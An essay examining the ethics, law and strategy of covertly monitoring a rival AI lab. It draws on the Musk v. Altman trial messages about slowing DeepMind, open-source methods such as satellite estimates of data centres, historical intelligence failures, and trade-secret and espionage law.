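# Covertly Monitoring a Rival AI Lab to Slow Its Work: Ethics, Law and Strategy

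## What covert monitoring of a rival lab is, and the case of DeepMind in 2018

Covert monitoring means gathering information about an organisation while hiding from it who is watching, how or why. In AI, the proposed targets are frontier labs, the companies and institutes that build the most capable models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Some people think that one of these labs is heading for a catastrophe, or for dangerous power over everyone else, and a few have asked whether somebody should secretly learn its plans and use them to slow it down. Companies in every industry watch their rivals, but this proposal is unusual because it is justified by the safety of people outside the industry.

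Most monitoring of rivals is lawful. Competitive intelligence is research on a competitor using public sources and people who are free to talk. For example, an analyst at one lab might read another lab's papers, try its products and follow its job advertisements. A trade secret is information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. At an AI lab, this could be a training method or the design of a model still in development. In law, "improper means" are wrongful ways of getting a trade secret, such as theft, bribery, deception or inducing someone to breach a confidence. Industrial espionage is getting a company's secrets by improper means for a competitor, a state or a cause. The definition makes no exception for good causes, so it includes bribing an engineer for secrets in order to benefit humanity.

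Covert monitoring and unlawful monitoring overlap, but either can occur without the other. A consultant who interviews a lab's suppliers without naming the client is hiding something from the lab but may be well within the law. An engineer who copies confidential files may have committed a crime even if they announce it the next morning.

People often confuse whistleblowing and verification with spying. In whistleblowing, someone with legitimate inside access reports wrongdoing or danger to a person or body able to act on it. A whistleblower and a spy may have the same document, but they differ in how they got it and whom they give it to. Verification is checking that each party is keeping an agreement, using methods the parties have accepted. An inspector may see more of a lab than any spy would, but does so with the lab's knowledge.

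### Who watches, and for what purpose

A lab's most obvious watcher is a competitor, and AI companies already sue each other over alleged theft of trade secrets. Elon Musk's xAI accused OpenAI of obtaining its trade secrets through a former xAI engineer, Xuechen Li. A San Francisco judge dismissed the suit in June 2026, saying xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). Hiring a rival's employee, even one accused of taking secrets, is therefore not in itself spying.

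An employee already has the access that a competitor lacks, and can use it for a new employer, for money, or out of conscience. According to Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*, OpenAI told a California federal court in October 2026 that a former worker had taken confidential files about an unreleased AI product and given the information to Apple, which had made nearly identical allegations of its own. This too is a commercial dispute. An employee who took such files to a regulator because they showed a danger would raise quite different questions.

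An outside campaigner, such as an activist group or a worried academic, has no product to protect and usually no access to the lab. Campaigners must therefore rely on public material or persuade an insider to talk, which can cross the line from research into inducing a breach of confidence. A state is better placed than any of these actors because it can compel labs on its own territory to answer questions and use its intelligence services to spy on labs elsewhere.

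Each of these watchers may have one of several purposes. Some only want to know how far along a rival is, whether it tests its models properly, or whether their own plans rest on a false picture of it. Others want to warn a regulator, the public or the lab's own board by giving them evidence of danger. Others want to slow the lab by hiring away its staff, suing it, obstructing its funding, exposing its secrets or damaging its work. These purposes are hard to separate in practice, because information gathered only to understand a lab can later help someone who wants to slow it. And when a competitor sets out to slow a lab, an observer has trouble telling whether it sincerely wants to prevent harm or is just pursuing its business interests, because it would take the same steps and profit from them either way.

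### The messages about Demis Hassabis

The best-documented AI case is of this last kind, in which people around a competitor discussed how to slow a rival. It became public through a lawsuit between people involved. Musk gave $38 million to OpenAI, which he co-founded in 2015. In 2024 he sued its chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business for their own benefit. The case, *Musk v. Altman*, went to trial in Oakland, California, in late April 2026, and the lawyers put years of private emails and text messages into evidence.

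The rival in those messages was DeepMind. Demis Hassabis founded it in 2010, sold it to Google four years later and ran it until August 2026, when he stepped down as chief executive to become chairman, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). Axios' *The death of AI idealism* reports that Altman and Musk founded OpenAI in good part to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI that equals or surpasses human intelligence) before Google and Hassabis could.

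Their fear was about power at least as much as accidents. Musk wrote to Brockman in February 2016 that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if DeepMind won, given what he called its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". Brockman testified that Musk brought up Hassabis "many, many times", and that the first thing he remembered Musk asking at one dinner about AI was whether Hassabis was evil. The Verge's *Google’s AI architect lived rent-free in Elon Musk’s head* collected this and similar material. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, another co-founder, partly shared the worry. In September 2017 they agreed with Musk that Hassabis might create an "AGI dictatorship", but argued that OpenAI should therefore not adopt a structure in which Musk could become a dictator.

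By January 2018 Musk was telling his co-founders that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". He left OpenAI's board the next month. On 16 February Shivon Zilis, who advised OpenAI and also worked for Musk, texted him about what to do next. PC Gamer's *Elon Musk, Sam Altman and the world's billionaires are terrified of the Google AI genius* quotes the messages most fully. Zilis wrote that she kept coming back to one thought, that a good future had "a very low probability" unless someone slowed Hassabis. Doing so was the only non-negotiable "net good action" she could see. She told Musk that he underrated his ability to "influence him directly or otherwise slow him down". She added that she was not a malicious person, but that it felt "fundamentally irresponsible to not find a way to slow or alter his path".

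Musk was not persuaded. He replied that they should talk by phone that night, and that he doubted he could do so "in a meaningful way". Zilis agreed to the call, said she would sleep better for having tried, and promised to drop the subject. One court copy of her last message has two redactions. The first appears to cover only a remark about how much Musk had on his shoulders, since a fuller version has those words in the same place. The fuller version has no text matching the second redaction.

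Zilis named no method in her message, and the phrases she used ("influence him directly", "alter his path") fit persuasion at least as well as sabotage, so a PC Gamer article's comparison of the message to the talk of a mob boss seems too strong. In another email, brainstorming options for Musk, she suggested they "find a way to get Demis", that is, bring him over to their side. *Musk's biggest loyalist became his biggest liability* (Lopatto, 2026) quotes her reasoning from the trial, which was that Hassabis was amoral rather than immoral and might think about humanity more if he spent time around Musk. None of this involves spying, but the February exchange does contain the moral argument on which a proposal for covert action would rest: the future is at stake, one man endangers it, and so it would be wrong not to act.

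At the trial, Zilis described the thinking of OpenAI's founders in similar terms. If AGI is more likely to be bad for humanity than good, she said, "it stands to reason you want it to happen as late as possible", and the founders often discussed how to avoid setting off an arms race. Yet in the same February conversation, Musk was planning to move three or four people from OpenAI to Tesla, where he hoped to build a stronger AI effort. He and Zilis wanted to slow DeepMind while speeding up a lab of their own, so they were poorly placed to judge impartially how dangerous a rival was.

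### What Musk's circle knew about DeepMind

Two later messages come closer to monitoring. In July 2018 Zilis emailed Musk a rumour that some DeepMind staff held private conversations over Twitter messages because they feared Hassabis might spy on their work email and chat. According to the rumour, part of an inner group also met without phones in a London coffee shop to talk away from him. The rumour was therefore about suspected surveillance inside DeepMind, though people outside the lab were passing it on. Zilis wrote that she had heard it "from both Altman and another friend", so it had passed through at least two people after its original source before it reached Musk. *All the evidence unveiled so far in Musk v. Altman*, Field's list of the trial evidence, includes the email as exhibit 819, but nothing else in the list confirms the story.

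In March 2019, while consulting Musk on the wording of an announcement about OpenAI's new corporate structure, Altman texted him that he had "some mild Demis updates to share". Musk agreed to speak by phone. The Verge called the message mysterious. Its meaning is unclear, though "mild" doesn't suggest a stolen secret. Altman might have meant gossip, a hiring story or something Hassabis had told him directly.

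The other sources of information about DeepMind in the evidence are ordinary. Hassabis wrote to Musk in January 2016, arguing that releasing AI openly was "actually very dangerous", and Musk forwarded the message to Altman and Sutskever. OpenAI had hired Sutskever away from Google, after a struggle that Musk says ended his friendship with Google's co-founder Larry Page. In December 2018, Musk told Altman that OpenAI's chance of mattering next to DeepMind was "0%. Not 1%", and supported this with a link to a New York Times article about DeepMind's chess program AlphaZero. He added that DeepMind was doing "a lot more than this", but didn't say how he knew.

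No exhibit or testimony documents a covert operation against DeepMind, and no published exhibit records what Musk and Zilis said on the telephone on 16 February or what Altman's updates were. The moves from text to telephone may look suspicious, since people sometimes call to avoid leaving a record, but people also call to discuss difficult subjects. Zilis testified that the founders often had "tricky topics" for Musk that might not be well received in a text message.

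The plea rested on a forecast about which lab would lead. Musk thought in 2018 that humanity's future lay in Hassabis's hands and that OpenAI was close to irrelevant. Eight years later, Axios described Google as struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Musk and Zilis may still have been right that AGI is dangerous, but their forecast was wrong, and slowing Hassabis would mainly have helped the labs that did lead.

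### Was Zilis Musk's informant at OpenAI?

The more serious allegation of secret information-gathering to come out of the trial concerns OpenAI, and it depends partly on what position Zilis held. She was not on OpenAI's board at the time of the February 2018 messages, although The Verge calls her a board member. She testified that she began as an unpaid adviser, offering ten hours a week, and joined the board in 2020 at Altman's invitation (Local News Matters, 2026). Documents from the period support her account. During the negotiations of 2017 and 2018, Musk seems to have proposed that Zilis and two of his aides take seats on the board, which he would have had no reason to do if she already had one. In April 2018 she wrote to Musk that Adam D'Angelo, the head of Quora, was about to take the seat Musk had left.

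The end of her board service is equally clear. A catalogue of trial exhibits on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, includes a text Zilis sent a friend on 25 February 2023 saying that she has to resign from the board. It also lists a joint stipulation in which the two sides agree on the board's membership. The dates matter because a director owes a company a duty of loyalty that an unpaid adviser mostly does not.

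Suspicion centres on another part of the 16 February exchange, which was public well before the trial. MLex's *Former OpenAI board member Zilis releases chats with Musk* (October 2025) noted that a federal judge had unsealed a 2018 conversation between Zilis and Musk about his departure. Zilis asked Musk whether he preferred that she "stay close and friendly to OpenAI to keep info flowing" or begin to pull away. She warned that the "trust game" was about to get tricky. Musk answered "Close and friendly", then described his plans to recruit OpenAI's staff.

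Zilis did pass information to Musk afterwards. In April 2018 she told him who was likely to pay for OpenAI's first funding round, and in July she sent him news of the round along with the DeepMind rumour. Local News Matters reported that she sometimes told Musk and his aide Sam Teller what was happening at the company after Musk left the board. In the CNN report *How a mother of Elon Musk's children became a key witness*, Gold described her as effectively a conduit between Musk and OpenAI's leaders until he started his own AI company in 2023.

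It is harder to say how much of this was covert. OpenAI's founders knew that Zilis worked for Musk and used her as a go-between for that reason. Altman was also giving Musk information himself. In November 2018 Musk told Gabe Newell, the co-founder of the games company Valve, that he still got updates "every few weeks from Sam Altman". Zilis did keep information about Musk from OpenAI. She knew by 20 August 2017 that he had frozen his donations, more than a week before he told Brockman and Sutskever, and she did not pass on his idea of putting his own people on the board. Later she concealed that he was the father of the twins she had in 2021, until a news outlet was about to report it in July 2022. Some directors then wanted her to leave, but Brockman and Altman voted to let her stay. Brockman testified that "we trusted her" to keep the conflict with Musk under control.

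Zilis denies having been an informant. Asked in court whether her job included funneling information to Musk while she served on the board, she answered "Certainly not", according to *Musk Companion, Former OpenAI Board Member Shivon Zilis Testifies in OpenAI Trial* (Luciano-Adams, 2026). She also said that she did not discuss her OpenAI work with Musk once she was a director. She explained the text about keeping information flowing as an attempt to find out whether Musk, who was still donating, wanted to stay involved during a "weird half breakup".

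Lopatto, who watched the testimony for The Verge, did not believe Zilis. OpenAI's lawyer established that Zilis had not remembered the half-breakup explanation at her deposition, and that she had since recalled other helpful details too. Lopatto thought it implausible that Zilis, who by 2023 had three children with Musk and saw him every week, knew nothing of his plans for xAI, or told him nothing about the Microsoft deals she approved as a director. These are fair reasons for doubt, though they rest on an observer's inference about what Zilis and Musk said to each other at home. But Zilis approved the 2023 Microsoft contract that Musk later made a centrepiece of his lawsuit, which is weak evidence that she was not acting as his agent.

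The denial is also limited to her years on the board, 2020 to 2023, and no published message shows her reporting to Musk in that period. Her own emails show that she did report to him in 2018, when she was an adviser. The word "informant" fairly describes what she offered Musk that February, but the charge that she was one as a director is unproven.

### The verdict, and an answer from DeepMind's side

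The trial did not settle any of this. On 18 May 2026, after less than two hours of deliberation, a nine-person advisory jury found that Musk had sued too late, missing the limits of three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day. The jury did not rule on the merits, according to Fortune's *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI* (2026). It also did not reach OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands", the doctrine that a party who has behaved badly in a matter cannot ask a court for fairness in it. OpenAI had based that defence on Musk's efforts to hire away its staff for a rival business, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. On Musk's third day of testimony, the judge stopped him from discussing human extinction, which she considered outside the scope of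 the case. So no court has considered whether fear of a rival's AI could excuse anyone's conduct.

OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, called Musk's suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", while Musk said he had lost on a technicality and would appeal, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* reported. By about October 2026 he had not appealed, because the district court had not entered the separate final judgment he had asked for. Musk's antitrust claims and OpenAI's counterclaims were still pending, and a mediator was trying to settle the whole dispute, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* (2026), a Chinese-language review of the litigation.

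DeepMind was not a party to the case. The most direct reply from its side came in November 2024 from Nando de Freitas, who had spent more than a decade there and reported to Hassabis. He was responding to an earlier release of OpenAI emails, including the one about an "AGI dictatorship", rather than to the Zilis texts. By then he was a vice-president at Microsoft AI, whose parent company was OpenAI's largest partner, so he had no obvious commercial reason to defend DeepMind. The Decoder's *Elon Musk vs. OpenAI is "beyond any HBO show"* (2024) quotes him dismissing most of the emails' claims about DeepMind as "absolute rubbish". He said its staff were simply scientists trying to work out intelligence and do good things with it.

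De Freitas also objected to how the critics had formed their impressions. DeepMind had opened its labs to "all these people, especially Elon", he wrote, "and they abused our openness." If that is right, Musk could see inside DeepMind without covert monitoring, because its researchers had shown him around. De Freitas still took the emails as an argument for more openness, so that the public, and not "a bunch of billionaires playing with scientists", would decide what happens to AI.

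## What the watcher needs to know and what can be learned openly

In 2018 Musk and Zilis discussed slowing DeepMind based on a forecast that turned out to be wrong. Making such a decision well requires knowing three things about the rival: how capable its unreleased systems are, how well it controls them, and what it intends to do with them. A lab with weak models can't do the world much harm, however careless or ambitious its leaders are. A lab with very capable models could be dangerous because it controls them poorly or because it means to misuse them, and the right response would depend on which. For example, a lab that is losing control of a model might welcome a warning, unlike one that plans to use it against others.

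Public sources reveal a good deal about all three, so the case for covert monitoring depends on what they leave out and whether a spy could find it.

### Capability

Frontier labs usually publish a system card with each major model, describing what the model can do and how it behaved in safety tests. Outsiders can also test the model themselves once it is on sale. But the watcher is worried about models the lab has not released, and these normally have no system card yet. Scientific papers can give earlier hints, though a lab has a commercial reason to leave out the methods that put it ahead. Job advertisements show which kinds of work a lab is expanding, but not whether that work is succeeding.

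Securities filings are a newer source. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft Form S-1, the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the American public. It made its filing public in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic files confidentially for an IPO, potentially beating OpenAI to Wall Street* noted that the public version would have to disclose material risks, including the company's legal battle with the US government. A company that misleads investors can face lawsuits and penalties, so it may be more candid in a filing than in a press release. But lawyers write filings for people deciding whether to buy shares, and a filing need not describe a model still in training.

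Data centres are much harder to hide. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how this research organisation finds and measures them. Its researchers start with news reports, company announcements and satellite images, looking in the images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. They count and measure the cooling fans to estimate how much heat the equipment can remove, and from that how much power the computers draw. Then they use what they know about the owner's chip purchases to estimate how many chips are inside and how much computing they can do.

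At a Google site in Omaha, Nebraska, for example, they saw seven cooling towers on one building, each with two fans 5.5 metres across, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. The cooling water flow given in a permit implies about 212 megawatts. Their first estimate for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin was 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for its size, because they had mistaken one kind of cooling equipment for another. They now expect about 80% of their power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

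Permits can show the owner's plans, which photographs can't. An application to run backup generators, for example, may list how many buildings the company intends to put up and how much power each will need. These sources let Epoch AI cover an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of 3 December 2026, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 30% to 79%. Companies can also buy this kind of research. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the research firm SemiAnalysis sells private clients its own model of data centre activity, which also draws partly on satellite images. With both public sources and commercial research available, a lab has little need to spy on its rivals to find out where they are building.

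Overhead images of data centers leave two serious gaps. Labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from cloud companies, and Epoch AI says that the arrangement for a given site is often secret, so the watcher may not know whose models are running there. The images also can't show whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

### DeepSeek-R1 and the limits of counting chips

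A watcher who knew exactly how many chips a rival had would still not know what its researchers could do with them. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. The US government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China to hold back labs like this one. Yet according to *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, R1 performed well at a small fraction of OpenAI's costs. American technology stocks fell a week after the release. The Cipher Brief's *Lessons for U.S. Intelligence from the DeepSeek Surprise* reported that senior policymakers from both the Biden and Trump administrations said they were surprised.

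AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a case against Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the theory that states will deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage. The essay argues that states would mostly watch chips, computing power and data centres, so they could miss a new algorithm, a new model architecture or a way of learning from less data. They could also raise false alarms. For example, if China stockpiled chips for a national cloud computing service, the United States might wrongly conclude that it was racing towards superintelligence.

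Chips still matter. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* points out that the company's much-quoted cost figure left out its spending on hardware, which reportedly included 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips and a cluster of 50,000 H800s. The University of Virginia's *DeepSeek’s Achievements and the Implications for Policy* found that DeepSeek still needed highly sophisticated chips and got them through gaps and delays in the export controls. Someone who knew those holdings would have taken DeepSeek seriously, but would still have had to guess how efficiently it used them. Even the holdings were in doubt more than two weeks after the release, when The Soufan Center (2025) still thought scepticism about DeepSeek's computing power and access to chips was warranted.

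Nobody outside the US intelligence agencies can be sure whether more spying would have prevented the surprise, because what the agencies knew is classified. But The Cipher Brief mentions reports that some Pentagon employees were using DeepSeek's chatbot as early as autumn 2024, and in December the company released V3, the model on which it built R1. Some of the warning was therefore available to anyone who tried the product, and the surprise may have been due more to inattention than to a lack of access.

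### Control and intention

The main public sources on control are documents that labs write about themselves. System cards report tests of whether a model deceives people, cheats on tasks or helps with weapons. Some labs also publish risk reports arguing that the danger from their models is acceptable, and a few give outside evaluators inside access to check the argument. California's frontier AI law, signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks, and to summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a new model. They must also send the state's emergency services office summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law exempts these summaries from public-records requests, so a regulator may know things that a rival or a campaigner does not.

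These documents are some evidence, since a lab that publishes a false one risks its reputation and sometimes a penalty. But the lab chooses most of the tests and can leave out whatever it considers commercially sensitive or dangerous. Outsiders seldom learn what models did inside the company, how often managers overruled safety staff, or how easily a thief could copy a model.

A spy might obtain some of that, but the most important fact about control may not be in any file. If a lab's own researchers don't know how a model would behave once it could act freely, a spy who stole their confidential memos would learn only what they believe and how confident they are.

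Intentions are even harder to learn. Labs publish missions, charters and policies, their executives give interviews, and a prospectus describes who will control the company, but all of this is meant for an audience. Private messages can be more candid, as the *Musk v. Altman* exhibits were, but those became public years after the events and still left it unclear what people meant, as with Zilis's plea to slow Hassabis. Leaders also change their minds, and colleagues may want different things, so a message shows only what its writer wanted at the time.

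### How far a report should change the watcher's mind

Suppose a watcher relying on open sources thinks there is a 10% chance that a rival is near some dangerous threshold, and then a secret source reports that it is. How much the report should change that estimate depends on how often the source is right and how often it raises a false alarm.

Suppose the source reports danger in 80% of the cases where it is real and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. If the danger is real at 100 of 1,000 labs like this one, the source reports it correctly at 80 of them and falsely at 180 of the other 900. That makes 260 reports, of which 80, or 31%, are true. A report therefore raises the watcher's estimate from 10% to 31%, but the rival is still probably not near the threshold.

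A second source with the same record also reports danger. If its errors are independent of the first one's, the second report confirms 80% of the 80 true alarms and 20% of the 180 false ones. That leaves 64 true and 36 false, so the chance that the alarm is true rises to 64%. But if both sources are repeating the same rumour, the second report doesn't change the chance.

| What the watcher has heard | Labs in real danger | Labs not in danger | Chance of danger |
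|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| One report | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Two independent reports | 64 | 36 | 64% |
| Two reports of one rumour | 80 | 180 | 31% |

The same calculation is quicker in odds. A 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9. Each independent alarming report multiplies the odds by 80/20, or 4, giving 4 to 9 and then 16 to 9. A reassuring report from the same source would divide them by 4, so one alarm and one reassurance would return the estimate to 10%. A watcher who collects only alarms will therefore overestimate the danger even if every source is honest.

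In a secret network, it is easy to mistake one rumour for two independent reports, because sources conceal where their information comes from. Zilis had heard the rumour about surveillance inside DeepMind from two people, who may have heard it from the same third person. The figures of 80% and 20% are also generous, since a watcher rarely knows a source's record. If the source raised false alarms half the time, one report would raise the chance from 10% to only 15%. These estimates also cover only capability. A watcher who put the chance of a dangerous model at 64%, and the chance that the lab would fail to control it at 50%, should put the chance of both at 32%.

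### The missile gap and Iraq's weapons

Governments can watch rivals far better than any lab or campaigner can, but they have still made large mistakes. In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, by the retired CIA analysts Bird and Bird, traces this "missile gap" to Soviet secrecy, poor intelligence and self-interest. The US Air Force stood to gain more than the other services from a large Soviet threat, and in 1960 its intelligence staff expected the Soviets to have about 200 of the missiles by mid-1961. The Army and Navy expected about 50, and the CIA's figure fell in between.

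The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the error by announcing in February 1959 that his country had organised mass production of the missiles. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact. An AI company can also benefit from boasting, since investors like to hear that it is ahead, and a watcher who fears the company may believe the boast too readily.

In September 1961 the US agencies cut their estimate of Soviet missile launchers to between 10 and 25, according to the State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate, NIE 11–8/1–61* (1961). The Air Force's intelligence chief dissented and put the number at about 50. One of his four reasons was that aggressive Soviet foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force, so he was inferring what he didn't know about Soviet capability from what he believed about Soviet intentions. The United States was ahead by 1961, and probably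 had been since 1959.

Much of the correction came from covert monitoring. From August 1960 the secret Corona satellites photographed more and more Soviet territory, and Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported in 1961 that Khrushchev was bluffing. But Bird and Bird stress how hard it was to prove that a large missile force did not exist. Analysts who believed in one could always place it wherever the satellites had not yet photographed, so ruling it out required full coverage of the possible launch sites. A watcher trying to show that a lab does not have some dangerous algorithm has no comparable set of places to check.

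A bad human source can contribute to a serious intelligence failure, as happened before the United States invaded Iraq in March 2003. American intelligence agencies had judged that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding a nuclear programme. The Commission on the Intelligence Capabilities of the United States Regarding Weapons of Mass Destruction's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that they had been "dead wrong" in almost all of these judgments. The agencies had collected little good information, analysed it badly and failed to make clear how much they were assuming. The commission found no sign that they had distorted the evidence, and they believed what they told the president.

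On biological weapons, the commission mainly blamed the agencies for relying on one Iraqi defector, a fabricator code-named Curveball, and failing to scrutinise his claims. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, he also influenced assessments on subjects where he claimed no inside knowledge. The commission also criticised the president's daily briefings for repeating questionable data under attention-grabbing headlines, which made the case look stronger than it was. Several agencies and a president acted on the kind of evidence listed in the table as a single rumour.

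Agencies are sometimes right, and when they are wrong they sometimes underestimate a rival. Zagorin's *No Holds Barred* notes that the same commission praised the discovery of Libya's nuclear programme. According to Houghton's University of Maryland dissertation, the Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb in 1949, almost four years before American experts expected one, so a watcher who always discounted alarms would have got that case wrong.

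### The German bomb and Joseph Rotblat

The Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build an atomic bomb, began largely because scientists feared that Germany would build one first. The historian Alex Wellerstein's Nuclear Secrecy Blog traces how that fear rose and fell. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that the Germans could be dropping atomic bombs in 1943. He had no intelligence on their work and assumed that they knew what the Americans knew. The assumption was reasonable, and it also helped him argue for speeding up his own programme. At about the same time, the Germans were deciding that a bomb would take too much effort and that nobody else was likely to succeed either.

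By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. It had an informant in Germany, the chemist Paul Rosbaud, and had seen no industrial effort on the necessary scale. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed in January 1944 that a German weapon was unlikely, but he would not accept this as final while any definite possibility remained. As with the Soviet missiles, a lack of evidence was not enough for someone who considered the danger intolerable.

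To find out for certain whether Germany had atomic weapons, the Allies sent the Alsos mission, a team of soldiers and scientists, into Europe with the invading armies. In November 1944 it captured documents in Strasbourg that its chief scientist, Samuel Goudsmit, later called irrefutable evidence that Germany had none. Quinn (2014), in *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*, quotes his observation that the capture came eight months before the first American test. Groves seems to have had some doubts until the following spring, when the Allies had seized the German scientists and their materials.

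The intelligence was right, came in time, and removed the original reason for the project, but the work continued. Its leaders had gradually turned from deterring Germany to using the bomb on Japan, which had no bomb. Someone who proposes to watch an AI lab might be asked in advance what discovery would persuade them to leave it alone. If they can't name one, the monitoring won't really inform the decision.

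Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist on the British team, was the only scientist who left Los Alamos, the project's weapons laboratory, because the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalled that his doubts began in March 1944, when Groves, who ran the project, remarked over dinner that the bomb's real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat had misunderstood Groves's intentions even though he worked inside the project. When it became clear late that year that the Germans had abandoned their bomb, he asked to go home, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Nuclear Secrecy Blog adds that other factors may have contributed to his departure.

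Rotblat thought most of his colleagues had no moral scruples about the work. Among those who had them, many wanted to see whether the theory was correct, some hoped the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers.

His request to leave also showed how closely the project had been watching him. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a thick dossier according to which Rotblat planned to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Rotblat had been meeting someone in nearby Santa Fe for reasons unconnected with the project, and he admitted that the visits broke a security rule. But the agents had reported conversations that never took place, and the dates they gave made these easy to disprove. The intelligence chief conceded that the dossier was worthless, but still forbade Rotblat to tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

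## Where lawful research on a competitor ends and crime begins

The agents who compiled Rotblat's dossier worked for a government at war. A rival lab or a campaigner has no government authority, and going beyond public sources can break several laws at once. US federal law matters most because most of the best-known frontier labs are American.

The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes it a crime to steal a trade secret, and sets higher penalties when the thief intends to benefit a foreign government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the secret's owner sue in federal court. A judge can order the defendant to stop using the secret, compensate the owner for its losses and hand over any gains from the secret. If the defendant acted wilfully and maliciously, the judge can add as much as twice that sum. Other federal laws cover hacking, secret recording, fraud and agreements between competitors.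 The table gives the maximum penalties for one person's first offence.

| Federal crime | Conduct | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of trade secrets (Economic Espionage Act) | Taking a secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner | 10 years, $250,000 |
| Economic espionage (same act) | Taking a secret to benefit a foreign government | 15 years, $5 million |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Getting information from a computer without permission | 1 year, or 5 if done for profit or to further another wrong |
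| Wiretap Act | Secretly recording other people's private conversation | 5 years, $250,000 |
| Wire fraud | Using phone or internet to get property by deception | 20 years, $250,000 |
| Sherman Act | Agreeing with others to restrain trade | 10 years, $1 million |

In the European Union, the Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 requires member states to give owners similar rights to sue. It forbids getting a secret by unauthorised access or copying, or by other conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices". Each country sets its own criminal penalties. Germany's maximum is normally three years in prison, and five in serious cases.

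### Public sources and former staff

Testing a rival's product is lawful in principle, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act does not count reverse engineering or independent discovery as "improper means" of acquiring a trade secret. The rival's terms of service may still forbid some uses, such as distillation, which means training a competing model on the product's answers, but violating those terms is usually a breach of contract, not a crime. Courts have treated public websites similarly. In *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn* (2022), a federal appeals court held that collecting profiles anyone could view was probably not hacking, though a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

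Even looking at a competitor's site can occasionally be improper. In 1969 an unknown client hired two photographers to fly over a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas, while the equipment for a secret process was still exposed. The photographers did not trespass or break any aviation rule. In *E. I. duPont deNemours v. Christopher* (1970), an appeals court still held that they had used improper means, because it thought DuPont could not reasonably be expected to put a roof over a building site. The decision applied Texas law and predates commercial satellites. Epoch AI's method of counting cooling fans is probably safe, because owners leave the fans in plain view and the fans reveal no secret process. Photographing the inside of an unfinished data centre from an aircraft would be closer to DuPont's case.

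Former employees may say what a lab was like to work for and what they think of its leaders. But their duty to keep its secrets normally outlasts the job, and persuading them to break it is an improper means of getting those secrets. Someone monitoring the lab can be liable even without asking for anything secret, if they use what an informant tells them when they know or have reason to know that the informant is breaching a confidence. The code of ethics of Strategic and Competitive Intelligence Professionals, the trade's professional body, requires members to disclose their identity and organisation before an interview, so a consultant who hides the client may break the code without breaking the law.

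### Hiring a rival's staff

A lab can learn a great deal by hiring a rival's engineers, and California makes this easy by voiding most contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. The lab risks breaking the law when it also seeks the rival's trade secrets.

xAI could not show that OpenAI had done this. By the end its suit rested on one event, a recruiting presentation in which Xuechen Li allegedly revealed how xAI trained its Grok 4 model. Judge Rita Lin found no adequate allegation that OpenAI knew, or should have known, that it was hearing trade secrets. Mondaq's *File First, Pay Later* explains her second reason, which is that passively receiving a secret does not count as "acquiring" it. An applicant who volunteers secrets therefore mainly exposes himself. OpenAI has since asked the court to make xAI pay more than $1 million of its legal fees.

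In a suit filed against OpenAI on 10 July 2026, Apple accuses Tang Tan, a former Apple executive who now runs OpenAI's hardware work, of using job interviews to draw out details of unreleased products. Apple also alleges that Tan asked applicants to bring prototypes with them (Gurman, 2026, *OpenAI engineer’s ‘LOL’ moment set stage for legal fight with Apple*). One applicant said he hadn't known that staff could take such things out of the office. Apple says that Chang Liu, a former Apple engineer, kept a company laptop and downloaded dozens of confidential files after joining OpenAI (Forlini, 2026, *Stolen laptops, data breaches, secret moles, and recruiting-as-espionage*).

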